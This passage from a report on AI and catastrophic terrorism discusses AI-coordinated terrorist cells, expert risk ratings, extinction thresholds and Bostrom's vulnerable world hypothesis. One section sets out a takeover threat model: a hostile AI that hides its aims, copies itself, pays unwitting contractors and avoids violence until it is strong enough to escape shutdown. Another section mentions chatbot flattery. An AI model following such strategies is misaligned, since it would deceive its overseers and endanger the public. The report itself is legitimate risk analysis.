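| Skill and materials | Expert advice | People must still obtain the materials and learn the work | Trials with novices, with small or uncertain gains |
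| Carrying out the attack | Live direction | Fear, mistakes and disobedience | Human handlers in Mumbai, but no known case with an AI |
| Surviving arrests | A leader whom the police cannot arrest | Someone can switch the system off | None from violent groups |

An AI might make the greatest difference to secrecy. Cells that follow one plan normally need a courier, who can expose many of them. An AI could instruct each cell of five separately, so that no member knew more than four others. If this worked, the group could follow a single plan and lose only a few cells a year.

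It would also put everything the police wanted to know in one system, so anyone who gained access could learn of every cell at once, as the police did on a smaller scale when they seized ETA's papers. An AI that never meets its recruits would have the same trouble as al-Sudani telling a believer from an informer. It might be better than he was at spotting inconsistencies, but police officers could use AI as well, perhaps to pose as many recruits at once. Nobody has tested which side would gain more.

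An AI might be a more honest leader than most. The commanders Shapiro describes worried about stolen money, and Aum's scientists told Asahara what he wanted to hear. An AI would have no use for stolen money, and it could compare hundreds of reports without getting tired or offended. But it would depend on those reports, and frightened or greedy members would still have reasons to lie. Today's chatbots can also be too agreeable, as Chail's was. If founders handed command to such a system but kept supervising it, it might flatter them as Asahara's followers flattered him.

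Members might not obey an AI at all. The suicide bombers Merari studied built up their commitment together in small cells. Some people form strong attachments to chatbots, but we can only guess whether thousands of them would risk their lives together on a chatbot's orders. A human-led group could partly avoid this problem by having familiar commanders pass on the AI's decisions, but that would bring back the middlemen the AI was supposed to replace and the risk that they would betray the group.

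Arresting every human member of a group would not shut down the AI directing it, but if the AI were discovered, a company running it on its servers could suspend the account or withdraw the model. A copy on the group's own computers would be harder to stop, though police could still seize the computers. Even if another copy started up elsewhere, it would have to regain contact with the remaining members and convince them that it was not a police trap.

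### How the experts rate it

Kempkey and colleagues considered three routes by which AI and smaller wars could make large-scale terrorism worse. They judged how likely each route was to increase the attempt rate, the success rate and severity as AI advances.

| Route | More attempts | More successes | Greater severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and technology spreading from war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
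| AI-assisted planning | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI-enabled coordination | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

The ratings use a British intelligence scale on which a "realistic possibility" means a chance of roughly 40–50%. They cover only whether each factor rises, not the size of the increase.

Coordination was the route they were least sure about. They thought the mechanism was plausible but wrote that "the evidence base is thin", since nobody had yet seen AI enable coordination that groups could not manage without it. They thought any of the three factors was unlikely to increase in the near term, because distrust, ideology and rivalry would still keep groups apart.

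These ratings mainly concern cooperation between separate groups, and states that might use AI to build up foreign allies quickly. Iran took four decades to build its network of armed groups through training, weapons and money. The group in the thought experiment has one aim and no rivals to reconcile, so an AI might help it more than the ratings suggest. But the group would be hiding from the police, whereas many of Iran's allies hold territory.

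### An AI that doesn't need followers

The discussion so far has treated the AI as a substitute for a human leader, but some writers on AI risk think a far more capable system would operate very differently from a terrorist leader. It could run many copies of itself, each as able as a skilled professional, which could earn money, rent more computers and pay people for ordinary work. A system with hostile aims would have good reason to avoid violence until it was strong enough to win, because an early massacre would prompt people to shut it down. On this view, the failures of Islamic State's planners are no guide to the danger from such a system.

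The usual reply is that until such a system had its own robots and factories, it would need people to guard its computers, move equipment and sign contracts, and any of them might become suspicious. It would also depend on power stations and supply chains that people run, so killing many people early could destroy what it needed to keep running. Defenders of the argument answer that it could run on existing equipment for years, and that people who think they work for an ordinary company have nothing to report.

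The copies would also have to trust one another. If they communicated in secret, a person or a rival AI might pose as one of them, and any method they used to check each other's intentions might also help the people trying to oversee them. Copies of one model with the same goals could trust one another more easily than strangers in a terrorist cell, so this objection is stronger against an alliance of different systems.

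The argument is right that the history of terrorism can't be used to set a limit on what a much more capable AI could do. For the same reason, that history isn't evidence that such an AI is likely to exist or to be hostile. The several thousand followers would also matter less to an AI that capable. They could betray it or make mistakes while it needed them, and it would have little reason to recruit them once it didn't. Police looking for a secret army might then miss the danger, because the people helping the AI would be paid contractors doing legal work for a company.

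## From mass casualties to global catastrophe

Whether a group or an AI could cause a global catastrophe depends on how bad the outcome has to be. This report defines a catastrophic attack as one that kills at least 10,000 people. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nick Bostrom, 2019) sets a much higher threshold for the "devastation" of civilisation: the death of 15% of the world's population (1.2 billion of the 8 billion people alive), or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

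Extinction would be harder still to cause. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, studied with his team whether an AI could kill everyone. He reports in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they concluded even a war using every nuclear weapon in the world would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team could not rule out extinction by other means, but thought every scenario would be "immensely challenging". The AI would need to have the goal of causing extinction, control the physical systems that could cause it, persuade people to help while hiding that goal, and keep working after society had collapsed.

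A human group would find the last of these especially hard, because its members depend on the society they would be destroying. But a group would not need to outlast civilisation to kill millions of people, so the difficulty of causing extinction is little reassurance about smaller catastrophes.

### Three routes to existential harm

Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three ways in which terrorists could cause extinction or a global collapse of civilisation.

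| Route | What the attackers do | Capability they need | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential attack | Kill on a global scale, or provoke states into doing so | Extremely high | Little for a direct attack, but states must react as planned if the attack is indirect |
| Sabotage of protective measures | Stop people from averting some other disaster | Often modest | The disaster must be imminent, with no time to try again |
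| Systemic harm | Carry out an attack that leaves the world less able to deal with other dangers | Low to high | Governments must respond badly, and another danger must arrive |

For a direct attack, they think biological weapons are the only existing weapons that terrorists could plausibly make and use on this scale. Terrorists could not get enough nuclear weapons. They might try to provoke a war between nuclear-armed states, but success would depend on how a few leaders reacted, and would probably be possible only if those states were already close to war.

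Sabotage needs less skill but much more luck. If an asteroid were about to hit the Earth, an attack that delayed the mission to deflect it could kill everyone. At any other time, the same attack would cost some money and perhaps kill some people. Similarly, if terrorists disrupted a climate summit, governments could hold another.

Attackers could cause systemic harm without wanting a global catastrophe. A deadly biological attack might lead governments to restrict research that scientists would later need against a natural pandemic. A long campaign of terrorism and repression might weaken many countries at once. Kallenborn and Ackerman compare this kind of response to an autoimmune reaction in *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*, a shorter version of their article published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative. The hypothetical group of several thousand could provoke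 such a response merely by being discovered.

Kallenborn and Ackerman consider it extremely unlikely that terrorists will do harm on this scale in the near or medium term. Ackerman told Stone (2023), in *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI*, that he would not lose sleep over it at the moment, and that he found sabotage much more plausible than a direct attack. These are judgements, because there has been no successful case to study. Kallenborn and Ackerman also warn that the failures of groups such as Aum may be a poor guide, because a group that succeeded might not share their faults.

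### What has changed since 2023

The judgement that direct attacks are so unlikely relied partly on the state of technology in 2023. Ackerman told Stone that an AI able to destroy humanity on its own did not exist, and might be five years away, 50 years away or impossible. AI systems have become far more capable since then. This does not show that such an AI is close, but the limits of 2023 systems are no longer a reason to be confident that direct attacks are so unlikely.

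Kallenborn and Ackerman also thought that a direct attack would take expertise and resources far beyond those of a typical terrorist organisation, or even one with a state sponsor, but they acknowledged that AI might lower this barrier considerably. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that current safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as an obstacle and may create a false sense of security. Novices who used the models of mid-2025 were no more likely to complete a series of laboratory tasks than those who did not, which counts against the strongest version of this argument. Newer models might give a different result.

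The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage over defenders in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage. This is only one study, and the balance could shift as defences improve.

Other premises have changed less. Few groups want humanity to end, and sabotage still depends on a disaster that is already on its way. But one of Kallenborn and Ackerman's examples of sabotage has become less remote. They imagined terrorists removing the safeguards from an AI more capable than any human, and companies are now closer to building systems that would need those safeguards. Existential terrorism is therefore probably more likely than it was in 2023, though nobody has a good way to estimate how much more likely.

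### When one success is enough

With most weapons, more attackers can kill more people. A shooting or bombing kills only the people within its reach, so a group that wants many more deaths has to carry out many more attacks or organise a much larger one. A contagious disease could keep spreading after its release, so the death toll would depend on the disease and on how well the world responded, and hardly at all on the number of attackers.

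Bostrom illustrates the difference with two imaginary technologies. Each takes five moderately skilled people a year of work. One produces a single nuclear bomb, and the other a biological agent that could kill billions after a single release. He thinks most cities would probably survive if the first existed, although an organisation like al-Qaida would become much more dangerous. He expects that the second would probably destroy civilisation within a few years, because only one team anywhere would have to succeed.

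The comparison fits the hypothetical group of 3,000 people in 600 cells because each cell has five people. Suppose each cell has the same chance of success and works independently of the others.

| Chance that a cell succeeds | Number of cells | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 3 | 96% |
| 10% | 600 | 60 | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 30 | 0.03 | 3% |
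| 0.1% | 600 | 0.6 | 45% |

In the world with the bomb, if each cell has a 10% chance of success, 600 cells would on average destroy 20 times as many cities as 30 would. In the world with the biological agent, the extra cells would hardly matter, because 30 would almost certainly be enough. The number of cells matters more when each is unlikely to succeed, but only because the group gets more tries. The cells wouldn't need a leader, a common plan or any knowledge of one another.

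The assumption of independence overstates the group's chance of success. If all 600 cells lack the same skill they need, they will all fail. An AI that supplied this skill would therefore help the group far more than one that coordinated its members, and it would help five people with no connection to the group almost as much.

### The doomsday button

Some writers on existential risk take this reasoning to its limit by imagining that everyone has a button that would end the world. Suppose there are 10 billion people, and that each has a one in 100 million chance of pressing the button in a given year. The expected number of presses is

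10,000,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 100

The chance that nobody presses it is about e^(−100), which is practically zero. Most people would consider someone with a one in 100 million chance of ending the world to be perfectly safe. Accidents alone could produce a chance that small, so nobody has to be evil for this to happen.

But the calculation assumes that every person on Earth has the power to end the world and that nobody can stop them. Changing either assumption changes the answer completely:

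| Who has a button | Presses that others stop | Expected successful presses per year | Chance of surviving the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | None | 100 | Practically zero |
| Everyone | 99% | 1 | 37% |
| Everyone | 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |
| 100,000 people | None | 0.001 | 99.9% |

Having few buttons does not guarantee safety if their owners are more likely to press them. If only 500 people had a button, each with a 1% chance of pressing it in a decade, the chance that at least one would press it would be about 99%.

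Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, gives a general version of the calculation. If E people or organisations can end civilisation, and each has a probability P of doing so in any year, the chance that civilisation survives for y years is

C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

This has the same form as the simple model of how long a group can keep a secret, because in both cases one failure is enough. The median survival time is about 0.7 / (E × P) years, so doubling the number of capable people halves it.

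*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) applies the formula to two different numbers of potential attackers, keeping P, the chance that any one of them attacks, at one in a million. If 180,000 people could end civilisation, its median survival time would be 3.8 years. If an attacker also needed a lot of money, so that only 2,755 people or organisations could do it, the median would be 251 years.

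The figure of 180,000 is roughly the number of people who had published at least five scientific papers on genetic techniques over eight years. Sotos accepts that far fewer people were engineering organisms. His model assumes that the weapon never fails, and it counts only people who can both make and deliver one. Publishing papers is very weak evidence of that ability, and nobody has shown that any private person has it today. If nobody does, E is zero and so is the danger from this source. The formula is a good warning about what would happen if the ability spread, but it doesn't predict whether that will happen.

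### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom asks what societies should do if such an ability might spread. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons could have been one if they had been easy to make from common materials.

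The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this Bostrom means a world with three features:

- States cannot reliably stop every person or small group from committing a serious crime.
- States have no reliable way of solving the most important problems that require them to cooperate.
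- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. If it is true, he thinks general protection would come from policing good enough to stop almost any attempt at mass destruction, and from global governance strong enough to make every state take part. Every state would have to take part because one country that refused to monitor its citizens could endanger all the others.

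Bostrom's most extreme illustration is a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers step in when it detects something suspicious. He estimates that at $140 per person a year, this would take less than 1% of the world's economic output. He also argues that governments might have to build such a system in advance, because a dangerous discovery could spread within days. They could leave it mostly switched off until it was needed.

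### Objections to Bostrom's remedy

Rulers could abuse these powers. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might stay that way permanently. Kallenborn and Ackerman note that some writers count a permanent global dictatorship as an existential catastrophe in itself. On that view, a terrorist attack that frightened governments into building the panopticon could lead to the kind of catastrophe the panopticon was meant to prevent.

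Surveillance might also produce more people who want to destroy the world. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule can radicalise both its supporters and its victims. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. The mechanism is plausible because secret prisons and torture after September 2001 helped jihadist recruiters, though the novel itself is not evidence for it.

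Ćirković would rather deradicalise potential attackers and map possible technologies in advance, so that researchers could avoid the dangerous ones. Such a map would be hard to make, and might help attackers as well as defenders. Bostrom doubts that reducing the number of would-be attackers would help much. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, and the number needed to devastate civilisation is between one and 1,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving their number would have only about a 10% chance of preventing disaster, because it would work only if more than 500 were needed. But this assumes that all 1,000 can already use the technology. If hardly any can, persuading one skilled person to give up could make a large difference.

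Another reply to Bostrom is that defences improve too. Better monitoring of outbreaks and faster medical responses could limit the harm from a biological attack without surveillance of the whole population. Bostrom supports such measures, and wants governments to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defence alone, because defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction, and the threat of retaliation may not deter terrorists. Sotos adds that a defence is useful only if people can deploy it before an attack spreads too far. These are good reasons to doubt that defences could make the world safe if many people had the means to cause a global catastrophe. But if serious attempts are rare, even an imperfect defence could prevent most of the expected deaths.

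The economist Robin Hanson questions whether the world is becoming more vulnerable. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage. He also worries that planning around very unlikely extremes leads to bad policy. The record of terrorism supports him so far, since no attack has killed as many people as those of September 2001. But a black ball might be a sudden discovery, with no trend visible beforehand.

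Probably the best reason to think the danger is low at present is that few people have both the motive and the skill. Suppose that 8,000 people worldwide want everyone dead, as in the earlier illustration, and that 200,000 have the necessary skill. If motive and skill are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.2, so there is probably nobody. If 8 million people had the skill, the expected number would be eight.

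Motive and skill may become linked, because someone who wants to destroy the world can set out to learn how. An organisation can also bring together people with the motive and people with the skill, as Aum tried to do. Learning and recruiting both take years and often fail, which gives the police time to act. An AI that supplied the missing skill would remove much of that delay.
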